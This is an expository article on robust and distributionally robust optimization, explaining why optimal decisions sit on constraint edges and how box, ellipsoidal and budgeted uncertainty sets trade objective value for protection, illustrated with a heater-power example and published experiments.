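# Robust and distributionally robust optimization against solutions that sit on the edge of a constraint

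## Why optimizing an inexact model leads to the edge of a constraint

Robust optimization is a branch of applied mathematics for making decisions when some of the numbers in the problem are uncertain. It requires the decision to satisfy its constraints for every value of those numbers in a chosen set, rather than only for a best guess. Distributionally robust optimization uses a set of probability distributions, and the decision must meet a requirement on an average or a probability under each of them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces robust optimization to work by Soyster in 1973 and credits the distributional version to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

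Robust and distributionally robust optimization both address a weakness of ordinary optimization. The best decision under a model usually lies on the edge of a constraint, so it may be unsafe if the model is slightly wrong. An AI system has the same problem when it plans with a world model, a mathematical description of how its actions affect its environment. Some proposals for guaranteed safe AI depend on such models.

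### Why the best decision has no slack

A decision x is the number or list of numbers that someone chooses. The objective is the quantity to maximize or minimize, and a constraint is a condition that the decision must satisfy, such as a limit on power or cost. The feasible set is the set of decisions that satisfy every constraint. A constraint is active when the chosen decision meets it with equality, leaving no slack. Most problems also contain numbers that nobody chooses, such as prices, demands or the properties of a machine. The nominal model is the model in which every uncertain number equals its best estimate.

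Suppose the goal is to maximize a linear objective such as 3x₁ + 2x₂. If a decision leaves slack in every constraint, a small enough increase in x₁ keeps it feasible and raises the objective, so the original decision was not optimal. The same argument works for any nonconstant linear objective, so at least one constraint is active at every optimum. When the constraints are also linear, standard software usually returns a corner of the feasible set, where at least as many constraints are active as there are variables.

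An optimum can lie inside the feasible set when the objective is curved and peaks there. For example, the most comfortable heating level may be well below the electrical limit, so a small error in the limit does no harm.

### Twenty-five heaters

Twenty-five heaters share a supply with a limit of 100 kW. All of them run at the same output x, and heater i draws aᵢ kW per unit of output. The operator wants the largest total output:

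maximize 25x subject to (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₂₅)x ≤ 100.

The operator estimates every aᵢ to be 1, and each true value lies within 0.2 of that estimate. In the nominal model, the constraint is 25x ≤ 100. The solution is x = 4, with a total output of 100 and an estimated draw of exactly 100 kW.

Each true coefficient is aᵢ = 1 + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the error. At x = 4 the true draw is 100 + 4(e₁ + … + e₂₅) kW, which can fall anywhere between 80 and 120. If the errors are independent, continuous and symmetric around zero, their sum is also symmetric around zero, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative. The heaters therefore break the limit with probability one half. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015) derive the same figure in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* for a general linear constraint with no slack at the nominal solution.

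That argument doesn't depend on the size of the errors. If the estimates were accurate to 0.002 instead of 0.2, the overruns would be a hundred times smaller but just as frequent. Making them less frequent requires leaving slack in the constraint. A violation is more likely when more constraints are active. In an engineering example from Computational Design Lab's *Reliability-based Design*, the optimum lies on two constraint boundaries. If two such constraints have independent, symmetric errors, both hold only a quarter of the time.

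Real planning problems behave the same way. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) opens with PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from the NETLIB library of test problems. At the solution reported by the commercial solver CPLEX, constraint 372 holds with equality to within machine precision. Many of its coefficients are figures such as −15.79081 that look like measurements or forecasts, and Ben-Tal et al. assume they are accurate to 0.1 percent. In 1,000 random perturbations of that size, the solution violated the constraint half the time, and in 18 percent of the perturbations it fell short by more than 150 percent of the required value.

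Such large violations come from subtraction. The left-hand side of constraint 372 subtracts terms totaling about 104,935 from a single term of about 104,958, leaving the required 23.4. An error of 0.1 percent in the subtracted terms is about 105, or four and a half times the requirement. The heaters have no such cancellation, and their worst overrun is 20 percent. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 NETLIB problems in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* and reported that errors of just 0.01 percent led to violations of more than 50 percent in 13 of them. The other 77 did not reach that level, so an active constraint makes a violation likely but not necessarily severe.

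Sometimes a constraint has no known formula, so a statistical model fitted to data takes its place. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, give the example of a cancer treatment with a limit on toxicity, where doctors have records of past treatments but no formula that links treatment to toxicity. They warn that relying on a single prediction can lead to an infeasible decision if the model is misspecified.

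*Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil, 2026) includes a small example in which the true constraint is q(x) ≤ 0 and the software has only noisy data about q. The software fits a linear model to nearby data, optimizes, and repeats from the new position. The true values of q at the first three decisions were 0.141, 0.0318 and 0.0197, so each decision was closer to the true boundary than the one before, but all three violated the constraint. An optimizer with many decisions to choose from also tends to pick ones that the model rates too favourably, which researchers call the optimizer's curse. The probability of a violation can then exceed one half.

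### Why averaging does not protect a hard limit

If every aᵢ has an average of 1, the average total draw at output x is 25x. A rule that only keeps the average draw within 100 kW gives x = 4 again, with nothing in reserve for errors.

Errors partly cancel. If they are independent and each is uniform between −0.2 and 0.2, the standard deviation of the total draw at x = 4 is about 2.3 kW, far less than the worst-case overrun of 20 kW. A few kilowatts of slack would prevent most overruns, but x = 4 leaves no slack, so the probability of an overrun is one half despite the cancellation. The cancellation also depends on independence. If one badly calibrated meter produced all the estimates, giving every heater the same error, the standard deviation would be about 11.5 kW.

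Averaging over the errors means averaging over many hypothetical sets of heaters that fit the same estimates, and spare capacity in one set is of no use in another. The real heaters have fixed coefficients, so if they draw 103 kW at x = 4, they will do so every day. Ben-Tal and colleagues argue similarly about PILOT4, whose true data are particular numbers that nobody knows exactly. They doubt that a probability distribution for those numbers, given the estimates, makes sense.

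In other problems the outcome does vary from one occasion to the next, and averages still give poor protection. Savage (2002), in *The Flaw of Averages*, tells of a statistician who drowns while fording a river that is three feet deep on average. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe the same problem in reinforcement learning, where software learns a task by trial and error over many runs, or episodes. In their example, the safety budget is 25 per episode, and a system incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within budget, but one episode in ten incurs four times the budget.

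The pattern also appears in trained systems. On one simulated navigation task, CPO, a standard algorithm, had a low mean cost of 19 over three training runs, but the mean over its worst tenth of episodes was 139. CPO also performed the task poorly.

An average is a good measure when good and bad outcomes offset each other, as they do in an energy bill. But if a breaker trips above 100 kW, drawing 97 kW one day doesn't make up for drawing 103 kW on another.

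### A buffer, an uncertainty set and an ambiguity set

The simplest remedy is a fixed safety buffer. Ben-Tal and colleagues mention that engineers designing a railroad bridge usually increase dimensions such as bar thickness by perhaps 30 to 50 percent. For the heaters, a buffer of 10 kW lowers the limit from 100 kW to 90 kW and gives x = 3.6. If every heater draws 1.2 kW per unit, the total is 108 kW, which still exceeds the original limit.

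A larger buffer would remove that risk, but no single size suits every plan. Suppose the operator could set each heater separately and had measured ten of them exactly. A plan that uses only those ten needs no buffer, so the 10 kW would be wasted. A plan that takes an estimated 90 kW from the other fifteen can reach 108 kW, so a 10 kW buffer would be too small.

An uncertainty set ties the reserve to the decision. It is a set U of values for the uncertain numbers, and the constraint must hold for every value in it. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, write the general form as

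f(x, u) ≤ 0 for every u in U,

where x is the decision and u stands for the uncertain numbers. For the heaters, the information that each coefficient lies within 0.2 of its estimate gives

U = {(a₁, …, a₂₅) : |aᵢ − 1| ≤ 0.2 for every i},

and the constraint becomes

(a₁ + … + a₂₅)x ≤ 100 for every (a₁, …, a₂₅) in U.

This single line contains infinitely many constraints, but for many sets there is an equivalent finite problem, called the robust counterpart. Gorissen and colleagues note that for the common types of set, this finite version contains an added safeguard term. Unlike a fixed buffer, the term depends on x. In the variant with ten measured heaters, it is zero for a plan that uses only those ten and grows with the output of the other fifteen.

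In the basic version of robust optimization that Ben-Tal and colleagues set out, the decision maker fixes the decision before learning the true data. The decision is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints for any data in U, but not for data outside it.

The same method works for an uncertain objective. One maximizes a new variable t and requires the objective to be at least t for every u in U. At the optimum, t equals the worst-case objective, so the added constraint is active even when the best decision lies in the interior of the original feasible set.

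An ambiguity set, written 𝒫, contains probability distributions for the uncertain numbers instead of values. The requirement concerns a probability or an expectation, and it must hold under every distribution in the set. For the heaters, 𝒫 could contain every distribution on U that gives each aᵢ a mean of 1, with the requirement

Pr_P[(a₁ + … + a₂₅)x ≤ 100] ≥ 0.95 for every P in 𝒫.

Kuhn and colleagues concentrate on expectations. They look for the decision x that minimizes the largest value of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)] over all distributions P in 𝒫, where ℓ(x, Z) is the loss that x causes when the uncertain numbers take the value Z.

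For a hard limit, it matters a great deal whether the constraint applies to a probability or an expectation. Suppose the operator keeps the same 𝒫 but limits only the expected draw. Every distribution in 𝒫 gives an expected draw of 25x, so the answer is again x = 4, and using a set of distributions has not protected the heaters.

The strictness of the 95 percent requirement also depends on the size of 𝒫. If 𝒫 contains a single distribution, the requirement is an ordinary chance constraint, which may fail with at most a stated probability. If 𝒫 contains every distribution on U, the limit must hold everywhere in U, as Ben-Tal and colleagues observe. One of those distributions puts all its probability on the case where every aᵢ is 1.2. Under that distribution the limit either always holds or never does, so requiring it to hold with 95 percent probability is the same as requiring it to hold with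 certainty.

In many families of uncertainty sets, a single number, the radius, controls the size. Bertsimas and colleagues say that, as a rough rule, a bigger set in a maximization problem lowers both the best achievable value and the probability of breaking the constraint. Kuhn and colleagues add that robust optimization can be too conservative because it treats all values in the set alike. In the heater example, the constraint must hold even when all twenty-five coefficients equal 1.2 at once, although independent errors would almost never produce anything close to that combination. An ambiguity set can account for how rare this is, provided the operator has evidence about the distribution of the errors.

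## Worst-case constraints and the tightened feasible set, 1973 to 2000

In robust optimization, the worst data in the uncertainty set determine whether a decision is acceptable. The statistician Abraham Wald had developed a general rule of this kind, now known as the maximin rule, by the 1940s. It selects the decision whose worst possible outcome is best. Suppose plan A earns 10 if demand is high and loses 5 if demand is low, while plan B earns 4 if demand is high and 3 if it is low. The worst outcomes are −5 for A and 3 for B, so the rule selects B. The rule uses no probabilities, so it would still select B if low demand were a one-in-a-million event.

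Wald's rule compares payoffs, but it can also handle a hard constraint if a violation counts as a payoff of minus infinity. In the heater example, let the payoff be 25x when the draw stays within 100 kW and minus infinity otherwise. An output x that breaks the limit for any list of coefficients in U then has a worst payoff of minus infinity. The rule therefore picks the largest x that keeps the draw within the limit for every list in U, which is the robust problem.

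### Soyster's formulation and its reputation for caution

Soyster's *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973) brought worst-case constraints into mathematical programming. A planner chooses nonnegative levels for several activities that use up resources. The planner doesn't know exactly how much of each resource one unit of activity j uses, only that the list of amounts belongs to a convex set Kⱼ. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) Total use must stay within the available resources for every choice of lists from these sets.

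This problem is an ordinary linear program in which every uncertain coefficient takes its largest possible value. The total use of a resource is a sum with one term per activity, and because activity levels are never negative, each term is largest when its coefficient is largest. Each activity has its own set, so all the coefficients in a constraint can reach their maximum together. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call this case "extremely conservative".

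For the heaters, every coefficient becomes 1.2 and the constraint becomes 30x ≤ 100. This gives x = 3.33 and a total output of 83.3, a sixth less than the 100 in the nominal model. But if the errors are independent and uniform, the chance that all twenty-five coefficients exceed even 1.1 is only about one in 10¹⁵.

Ben-Tal and colleagues know of only two publications on the subject in the two decades after Soyster's. Several groups independently revived the subject around 1997, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) defined robust solutions for a broad class of convex problems. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute the surge of interest to this work, better computers, and interior-point methods, which solve large convex problems quickly. These methods made it practical to use uncertainty sets that exclude the most unlikely combinations of errors.

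### From infinitely many constraints to one

Take a single constraint a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, or a′x ≤ b for short. Write each uncertain coefficient as

aᵢ = āᵢ + dᵢzᵢ,

where āᵢ is the estimate, dᵢ is the largest error that the decision maker expects, and zᵢ is the error measured in units of dᵢ. For the heaters, āᵢ = 1 and dᵢ = 0.2. If Z is the set of scaled errors, the robust constraint is

ā′x + (d₁x₁z₁ + … + dₙxₙzₙ) ≤ b for every z in Z.

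For a fixed decision x, the inequality holds for every z exactly when it holds for the z that makes the bracket largest. The infinite family of inequalities therefore reduces to one, and the remaining task is to find a formula for the bracket's maximum.

A box allows each zᵢ to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, regardless of the others, so each term can be maximized separately. The worst zᵢ is 1 if xᵢ is positive and −1 if xᵢ is negative, and either way the term contributes dᵢ|xᵢ|. The robust counterpart is

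ā′x + d₁|x₁| + … + dₙ|xₙ| ≤ b.

Absolute values aren't linear, but replacing each |xᵢ| with a new variable uᵢ, where −uᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, leaves a linear program. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that bounding a sum of n absolute values takes 2n + 1 linear inequalities with these extra variables and 2ⁿ without them. For n = 25, that is 51 inequalities instead of about 33.6 million.

An ellipsoid limits the errors jointly, by requiring z₁² + … + zₙ² ≤ θ². The number θ is the radius. One error can be large only if the others are small. The bracket is the inner product of z with the scaled decision (d₁x₁, …, dₙxₙ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, and it reaches that value when the vectors point in the same direction. Since z has length at most θ, the robust counterpart is

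ā′x + θ√(d₁²x₁² + … + dₙ²xₙ²) ≤ b.

Both counterparts increase the nominal left-hand side by a multiple of the scaled decision's norm, a measure of its size. The box uses the sum of absolute values with a multiplier of 1, and the ellipsoid uses the ordinary length with a multiplier of θ. The ellipsoid's constraint is no longer linear, but Ben-Tal and Nemirovski note that interior-point methods solve problems of this type with about the same effort as linear programs of similar size.

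The worst z usually changes with x. If the operator shifts output from one heater to another, the most harmful errors in the ellipsoid change too, so no single pessimistic list of coefficients can replace the whole set. Soyster's problem is an exception because its uncertainty set is a box and its decisions are nonnegative, so the worst case is always the corner where every coefficient is at its upper limit.

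Gorissen and colleagues describe a general method for other sets defined by linear inequalities, including the budgeted sets of the early 2000s. Finding the worst z is a linear program, so it has a dual, a minimization problem with the same optimal value. To show that the robust constraint holds, it is enough to find one dual solution with a small enough value, because the minimum can be no larger. The dual variables can therefore be added to x as unknowns in one finite linear program.

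When no convenient formula exists, Gorissen and colleagues recommend an alternating search. The software solves the problem for the nominal data, looks for the data in U under which the solution violates the constraints most, adds them to the list of cases and solves again. It stops when it can no longer find a violation. This helps with some nonlinear constraints, for which even a box-shaped U can make the counterpart computationally intractable.

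### The heaters with an ellipsoid

With all heaters at output x, the length of the scaled decision is 0.2x√25 = x, so the ellipsoidal constraint is 25x + θx ≤ 100. With θ = 2.448, x is 3.64 and the total output is 91.1. Replacing the box with the ellipsoid therefore restores almost half of the output lost under the box.

The multiplier 2.448 comes from a probability bound. Suppose the scaled errors are independent, symmetric around zero and between −1 and 1. Let S be the bracketed sum and L the length of the scaled decision. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski state that

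Pr(S > θL) ≤ exp(−θ²/2).

The proof first bounds the mean of exp(λczᵢ) for any λ > 0 and any number c. By symmetry, this mean equals the mean of cosh(λczᵢ), which is at most cosh(λc) and hence at most exp(λ²c²/2). Setting c = dᵢxᵢ gives a bound for each error, and because the errors are independent, these bounds can be multiplied together to show that the mean of exp(λS) is at most exp(λ²L²/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability that S exceeds θL is then at most exp(λ²L²/2 − λθL), and choosing λ = θ/L gives exp(−θ²/2). This bound equals 0.05 when θ = √(2 ln 20), or about 2.448.

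The following table compares the three plans when each coefficient is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, the most extreme symmetric errors within the bounds. A shared error means that all twenty-five coefficients take the same value.

| Plan | Output per heater | Total output | Chance of overrun, independent errors | Chance of overrun, shared error | Largest possible draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
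| Nominal | 4.00 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 120 kW |
| Ellipsoid, θ = 2.448 | 3.64 | 91.1 | 0.7% | 50% | 109 kW |
| Box | 3.33 | 83.3 | 0% | 0% | 100 kW |

With independent errors, the ellipsoidal plan's actual risk of an overrun is far below the 5 percent bound. If the errors are uniform instead, it overruns less than once in 50,000 cases. With a shared error, it overruns as often as the nominal plan in the table, or about a quarter of the time if the shared error is uniform. The box plan is safe in all these cases because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the errors are related.

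The ellipsoid contains none of the possible outcomes in the table. Each scaled error is 1 or −1, so their squares add up to 25, while the ellipsoid allows only about 6. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give a similar example with θ = 6 and more than 36 uncertain numbers, where the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome but the probability of a violation is below one in ten million. This works because whether a fixed decision violates the constraint depends only on the weighted sum of the errors, in which independent errors largely cancel. The ellipsoid needs to cover the likely values of that sum, which it can do without containing the true coefficients.

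### Why the robust optimum lies on a new edge

The tightened feasible set consists of the decisions that are feasible for every member of U. It lies inside the original feasible set if U contains the nominal coefficients. Suppose the objective is linear, c′x with c ≠ 0, and let x* be a robust optimum.

Like the nominal optimum, x* lies on the boundary of the set. If it were in the interior, a short enough step in the direction of c would give another robust decision with a higher objective value.

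If U is closed and bounded, then at a boundary point x* some constraint has no slack for at least one member of U. Suppose instead that every constraint had slack throughout U. The smallest slack would be some positive number s, and the coefficient vectors would have lengths no greater than some positive number M. Moving x* by less than s/M would change each left-hand side by less than s, so all nearby decisions would be feasible too, and x* would be in the interior.

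Robust optimization therefore tightens the constraint, but the solution can still sit on its edge. In the box plan, the heaters draw exactly 100 kW when every coefficient is 1.2. If the operator misjudged the meters and every coefficient is really 1.25, they draw 104.2 kW. The optimizer again left no margin beyond what the model required, so the plan is guaranteed to stay within the limit only if the true coefficients lie in the set.

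When the true data fall outside U, the constraint violation grows in proportion to the error. Ben-Tal and colleagues also describe an extension that limits this growth by requiring the violation to stay below a chosen multiple of the distance between the true data and U. This helps when a small violation does little damage, but it helps less when any violation trips a breaker.

Tightening can also leave no feasible decision. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example with two nonnegative variables that must satisfy x₁ + x₂ = 1 and

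p₁x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + p₂x₂ ≥ 1.

The uncertain numbers p₁ and p₂ add up to 2, and each lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Every individual case has a solution, since (1, 0) works if p₁ is at least 1 and (0, 1) works otherwise. But no decision fixed in advance works in every case. It would need x₁ = 0 to work when p₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0 to work when p₂ = 0.5, but x₁ and x₂ must add up to 1. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove that if the data of different constraints vary independently and the feasible sets are bounded, the robust problem is exactly as hard to satisfy as its worst individual case.

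### A margin that depends on the decision

Because the safeguard terms depend on x, they change which decision is best as well as how close it comes to the limit.

Ben-Tal and colleagues illustrate this with a drug manufacturer that can extract an active ingredient from two raw materials. At the estimated concentrations, a gram of the ingredient costs $10,000 from material I and $9,995 from material II. Under the nominal plan, the company therefore buys only material II, for a projected profit of $8,820. But the concentration in material II can be 2 percent lower than estimated. If it is, the company has to reduce production and its profit falls 21 percent to $6,929.

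The concentration in material I varies by only 0.5 percent. In the worst case, a gram of the ingredient costs about $10,050 from material I and $10,199 from material II, so the robust plan buys only material I. Its profit is $8,295, 6 percent less than the nominal plan's projected profit. A fixed reserve of the ingredient would not have caused this switch, because material II would still have looked slightly cheaper.

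Relying on inputs with small errors reduces the safeguard under both a box and an ellipsoid, but spreading a decision over many inputs reduces it only under an ellipsoid. Suppose the operator can control the heaters separately and needs a total output of 50. With the box, the safeguard is 10 kW whether one heater produces everything or all twenty-five share the load equally. With the ellipsoid, it is 24.5 kW for one heater and 4.9 kW for twenty-five, because independent errors partly cancel.

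The 24.5 kW is more than necessary, since a single heater at output 50 can exceed its estimated draw by at most 10 kW. Ben-Tal and colleagues also derive the counterpart for the overlap of a box and an ellipsoid, which gives safeguards of 10 kW for one heater and 4.9 kW for twenty-five.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski tested the effect of spreading money across an artificial portfolio of 150 shares. The estimated returns were evenly spaced from 15 to 20 percent, and shares with higher estimates had larger possible errors. The nominal plan put all the money into the share with the highest estimate and had an even chance of losing 9 percent. With a box, the robust plan would have put everything into the share with the best worst-case return. With an ellipsoid of radius 1.5, it divided the money equally among all 150 shares. Its average return was about 18 percent, and it made at least 11 percent in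 every one of 3,600 simulations. Spreading was at its most effective here because the simulated returns were independent. The plan would offer much less protection in a market crash that hit all the shares together.

### What robustness cost in the NETLIB study

The NETLIB study of 2000 tested these methods on problems other people had written. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski set out to measure how badly small errors affected the nominal solutions, compute robust solutions where the damage was large, and find how much those solutions worsened the objective.

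They had no record of how accurate the data in the 90 problems were, so they guessed from the numbers themselves. In a 2002 survey, Ben-Tal and colleagues explain that the study treated simple fractions, with denominators up to 100, as exact. It treated most other coefficients as uncertain, but not those in equality constraints. An equality can hold for every value in a box of uncertain coefficients only if the variables they multiply are zero, so allowing uncertainty there would have made many problems impossible to solve. The study therefore did not test what happens when coefficients in equality constraints are wrong.

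Ben-Tal and colleagues report that errors of 0.01 percent caused violations of more than 100 percent in six of the 13 badly affected problems. The worst was PILOT4, at 210,000 percent. That figure must come from a constraint other than number 372, which even errors of 0.1 percent can violate by at most 450 percent. Random errors of 0.1 percent violated constraint 372 by 125 percent on average.

Protecting against errors of 0.1 percent worsened the objective value by no more than 1 percent in any problem, and the box and the ellipsoid gave similar results. The drug example suggests that these losses may have been small because the nominal optimum was only slightly better than an alternative much less sensitive to errors. With errors of 1 percent, 27 of the 90 nominal solutions had severe violations, and protecting against those errors worsened the objective value by up to 10 percent in some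 problems.

An antenna design in the 2002 survey shows a larger loss. The designer weights 40 rings so that the antenna receives signals well from one range of directions and as little as possible from the others. The nominal design reduces the unwanted sensitivity to 0.018, compared with a wanted sensitivity of about 1. But the devices that set the weights are inexact, and an error of 0.1 percent in a weight has the same effect as an error of 0.1 percent in every coefficient that multiplies it. With random errors of that size, the nominal design's unwanted sensitivity rose to between 97 and 536.

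The unwanted sensitivity was about 0.065 for the ellipsoidal design and 0.11 for the box design, several times the nominal figure of 0.018. But real devices could never achieve 0.018, so this comparison overstates the performance lost by making the designs robust. Ben-Tal and colleagues had designed both for errors of 0.1 percent. When the errors were twenty times larger, the unwanted sensitivity stayed below 0.072 for the ellipsoidal design and below 0.116 for the box design. The ellipsoidal design then missed its other requirements by at most 0.009, and the box design still met all of them.

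## The price of robustness and the budget of uncertainty, 2004 to 2014

An ellipsoid worsens the optimal value less than a box does because it leaves out unlikely combinations of errors, but it turns a linear constraint into a nonlinear one. *The Price of Robustness* (2004), by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, introduced a set that also leaves out such combinations but keeps the constraint linear. The set lets each coefficient vary over its full range but limits how many can reach their worst values together. This limit, written Γ (gamma), is called the budget of uncertainty, and it controls the size of the set as the radius does for an ellipsoid.

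The price of robustness is the nominal objective value that the decision maker gives up for protection. If a constraint has n uncertain coefficients, setting the budget of uncertainty Γ to 0 gives the nominal problem, with no loss of objective value, and setting it to n gives Soyster's box, with the largest loss.

### From a budget to linear constraints

In terms of the scaled errors zᵢ, the budgeted set requires

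|zᵢ| ≤ 1 for every i, and |z₁| + … + |zₙ| ≤ Γ.

Let vᵢ = dᵢ|xᵢ| be the most that error i can add to the left-hand side of the constraint. The worst case applies the budget Γ to the largest vᵢ. If Γ is 12, the safeguard is the sum of the twelve largest vᵢ. If Γ is 12.24, the safeguard also includes 24 percent of the thirteenth largest.

One could write a separate inequality for every group of coefficients that might go wrong. For the heaters with Γ = 12, there are 5,200,300 groups of twelve. Duality makes the list unnecessary. For a fixed decision, finding the worst case means choosing wᵢ = |zᵢ| to

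maximize v₁w₁ + … + vₙwₙ subject to 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1 and w₁ + … + wₙ ≤ Γ.

The dual problem has a variable λ for the budget and a variable pᵢ for each limit wᵢ ≤ 1:

minimize Γλ + p₁ + … + pₙ subject to λ + pᵢ ≥ vᵢ, λ ≥ 0 and pᵢ ≥ 0.

Any λ and pᵢ that satisfy these conditions give an upper bound on the safeguard. Since vᵢ is at most λ + pᵢ, the sum of the vᵢwᵢ is at most the sum of the (λ + pᵢ)wᵢ, which is at most Γλ + p₁ + … + pₙ. The bound is exact when λ equals the smallest vᵢ that receives any of the budget and each pᵢ equals vᵢ − λ, or zero if that is negative.

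The robust counterpart adds the dual variables to the decision:

ā′x + Γλ + p₁ + … + pₙ ≤ b,

λ + pᵢ ≥ dᵢuᵢ, −uᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, λ ≥ 0 and pᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

These constraints are all linear. The heaters' outputs are never negative, so uᵢ can equal xᵢ. One main inequality and 25 linking inequalities then replace the 5.2 million.

Budgeted sets also suit problems made up of yes-or-no choices. Suppose a driver knows the usual travel time of each road and the longest delay it might suffer, and wants the route that is fastest when its Γ worst delays all happen. For a fixed λ, the dual turns this into an ordinary shortest-route problem, in which each road's time is its usual time plus any part of its delay above λ. For a fixed route, the total changes linearly with λ except at the values of the delays, so it is enough to try λ = 0 and each of the n delays. Bertsimas and colleagues describe the general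 result that a robust problem of this kind can be solved by solving at most n + 1 nominal problems. By contrast, if the uncertainty set consists of just two arbitrary lists of travel times, finding the route with the best worst case is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known.

### The probability of a violation

If at most Γ coefficients differ from their estimates, a robust decision satisfies the constraint with certainty, however the errors are related. Usually all the coefficients differ a little, so Bertsimas and Sim also bound the probability of a violation. They assume independent, symmetric errors, as in the ellipsoid's bound. Then

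Pr(violation) ≤ exp(−Γ²/2n).

The proof reuses the inequality behind the ellipsoid. Take Γ to be a whole number, let T be the group of Γ coefficients with the largest vᵢ, and let λ be the smallest vᵢ in T. Choose the signs of the errors so that a positive zᵢ raises the left-hand side. The safeguard equals the sum of the vᵢ in T, so a violation requires

v₁z₁ + … + vₙzₙ > sum of vᵢ over T.

Moving the terms for T to the right leaves the sum of vᵢ(1 − zᵢ) over T on that side. This is at least λ times the sum of (1 − zᵢ), because no vᵢ in T is below λ. Dividing by λ and rearranging shows that a violation requires a weighted sum of the errors to exceed Γ, with weight 1 for each coefficient in T and vᵢ/λ for each of the others. No weight exceeds 1, so the list of weights has length at most √n. The ellipsoid's inequality, with θ equal to Γ divided by that length, then gives the bound. (If λ is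 zero, the errors outside T have no effect and a violation is impossible.)

The exponential bound requires the errors to be independent, but their distributions need not be symmetric. *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2025) lists the guarantee for budgeted sets under the weaker assumption that the errors are independent, bounded and zero on average.

The bound depends on n, the number of uncertain coefficients in the constraint, including those that the final decision multiplies by zero. The operator has to choose Γ before knowing how many coefficients will matter.

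### The heaters under a budget

For 25 heaters, the bound equals 5 percent when Γ = √(2 × 25 × ln 20), or about 12.24. At a common output x, each error can add at most 0.2x, so the safeguard is 12.24 × 0.2x = 2.448x. The constraint 25x + 2.448x ≤ 100 allows x to be at most 3.64, for a maximum total output of 91.1, compared with 83.3 for full protection and 100 for none.

The ellipsoid also gave 91.1. When all the vᵢ equal some v, the budgeted safeguard is Γv and the ellipsoidal one is θv√n. These are equal if Γ = θ√n, which is also the condition for the two probability bounds to agree.

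The agreement ends when the heaters run at different outputs. Take again the operator who needs a total output of 50, divided equally among the heaters in use:

| Heaters in use | Budget, Γ = 12.24 | Ellipsoid, θ = 2.448 | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.9 kW | 4.9 kW | 10 kW |
| 10 | 10 kW | 7.7 kW | 10 kW |
| 1 | 10 kW | 24.5 kW | 10 kW |

Neither the budgeted set nor the ellipsoid is always less conservative than the other. With ten heaters, the budget is large enough for every relevant coefficient to reach its worst value, so the budgeted set is as conservative as the box. With one heater, the ellipsoid requires a larger safety margin than necessary, and the budgeted set avoids this.

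Bertsimas and Sim also prove a sharper bound, though it relies on symmetry. It resembles the chance of getting many more heads than tails in n tosses of a fair coin. For the heaters, it guarantees a risk of at most 5 percent with Γ = 9.24 and raises the total output to 93.1. The extra two units come from a better calculation of the risk, with no new information about the heaters.

### The knapsack experiment

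Bertsimas and Sim tested the price of robustness on a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. There were 200 items, with estimated weights from 20 to 29 and values from 16 to 77, and the limit was 4,000. Each true weight could differ from its estimate by up to 10 percent. The nominal solution was worth 5,592.

The table gives their results at four budgets, with the exponential bound added for comparison.

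| Γ | Value | Loss | Exponential bound on violation | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 5,585 | 0.13% | 98% | 44.9% |
| 36.8 | 5,506 | 1.54% | 3.4% | 0.57% |
| 82 | 5,408 | 3.29% | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 200 million |
| 200 | 5,283 | 5.50% | 0 | 0 |

Giving up 1.54 percent of the value lowers the guaranteed limit on the risk of violating the constraint to 0.57 percent. The last step, from a risk of one in 200 million to zero, requires giving up another 2.2 percent of the value, which is too much for so small a reduction if the errors are independent.

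These figures depend on the problem as well as the method. At Γ = 36.8, the safeguard can be no more than 107 units of weight, under 3 percent of the limit, because the errors are small and largely cancel. Full protection has the same effect as cutting the limit by 9 percent, from 4,000 to about 3,636, but the value falls only 5.5 percent because the items differ in value per unit of weight and the optimizer drops those with the least.

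Bertsimas and colleagues compared robust portfolios with ones that minimized the exact probability of a loss for a given expected return. They divided money among ten share and bond indices and cash, using 300 monthly returns, which they treated as the true distribution in the exact problem. The ellipsoidal portfolios came close to the exact optimum, with a probability of loss at most 2 or 3 percentage points higher. The budgeted portfolios were generally more cautious than the ellipsoidal ones, so their price of robustness was higher. All 600 robust problems together took less than ten minutes to solve, while eight exact problems took 5.2 hours.

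Bertsimas and colleagues then changed every return at random by up to 1 percent. The probability of loss rose by as much as 5 or 6 percentage points for the exact portfolios. It hardly moved for the budgeted ones, even when the changes reached 5 percent. The budgeted portfolios had looked overcautious only because the first test was run as if the historical data were exactly right.

### When robustness is cheap and when it is expensive

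With n independent errors of similar size, the budget needed for a fixed level of risk grows only in proportion to √n. For a 5 percent bound, the budget must allow for about half the coefficients being at their worst when n is 25, a quarter when n is 100 and a fortieth when n is 10,000. If 2,500 small heaters shared the 100 kW supply, with the same relative errors as before, the total output would be 99.0 and the price of robustness about 1 percent. With five heaters or fewer, the required budget exceeds n, so the operator has to protect against every coefficient being at its worst at once.

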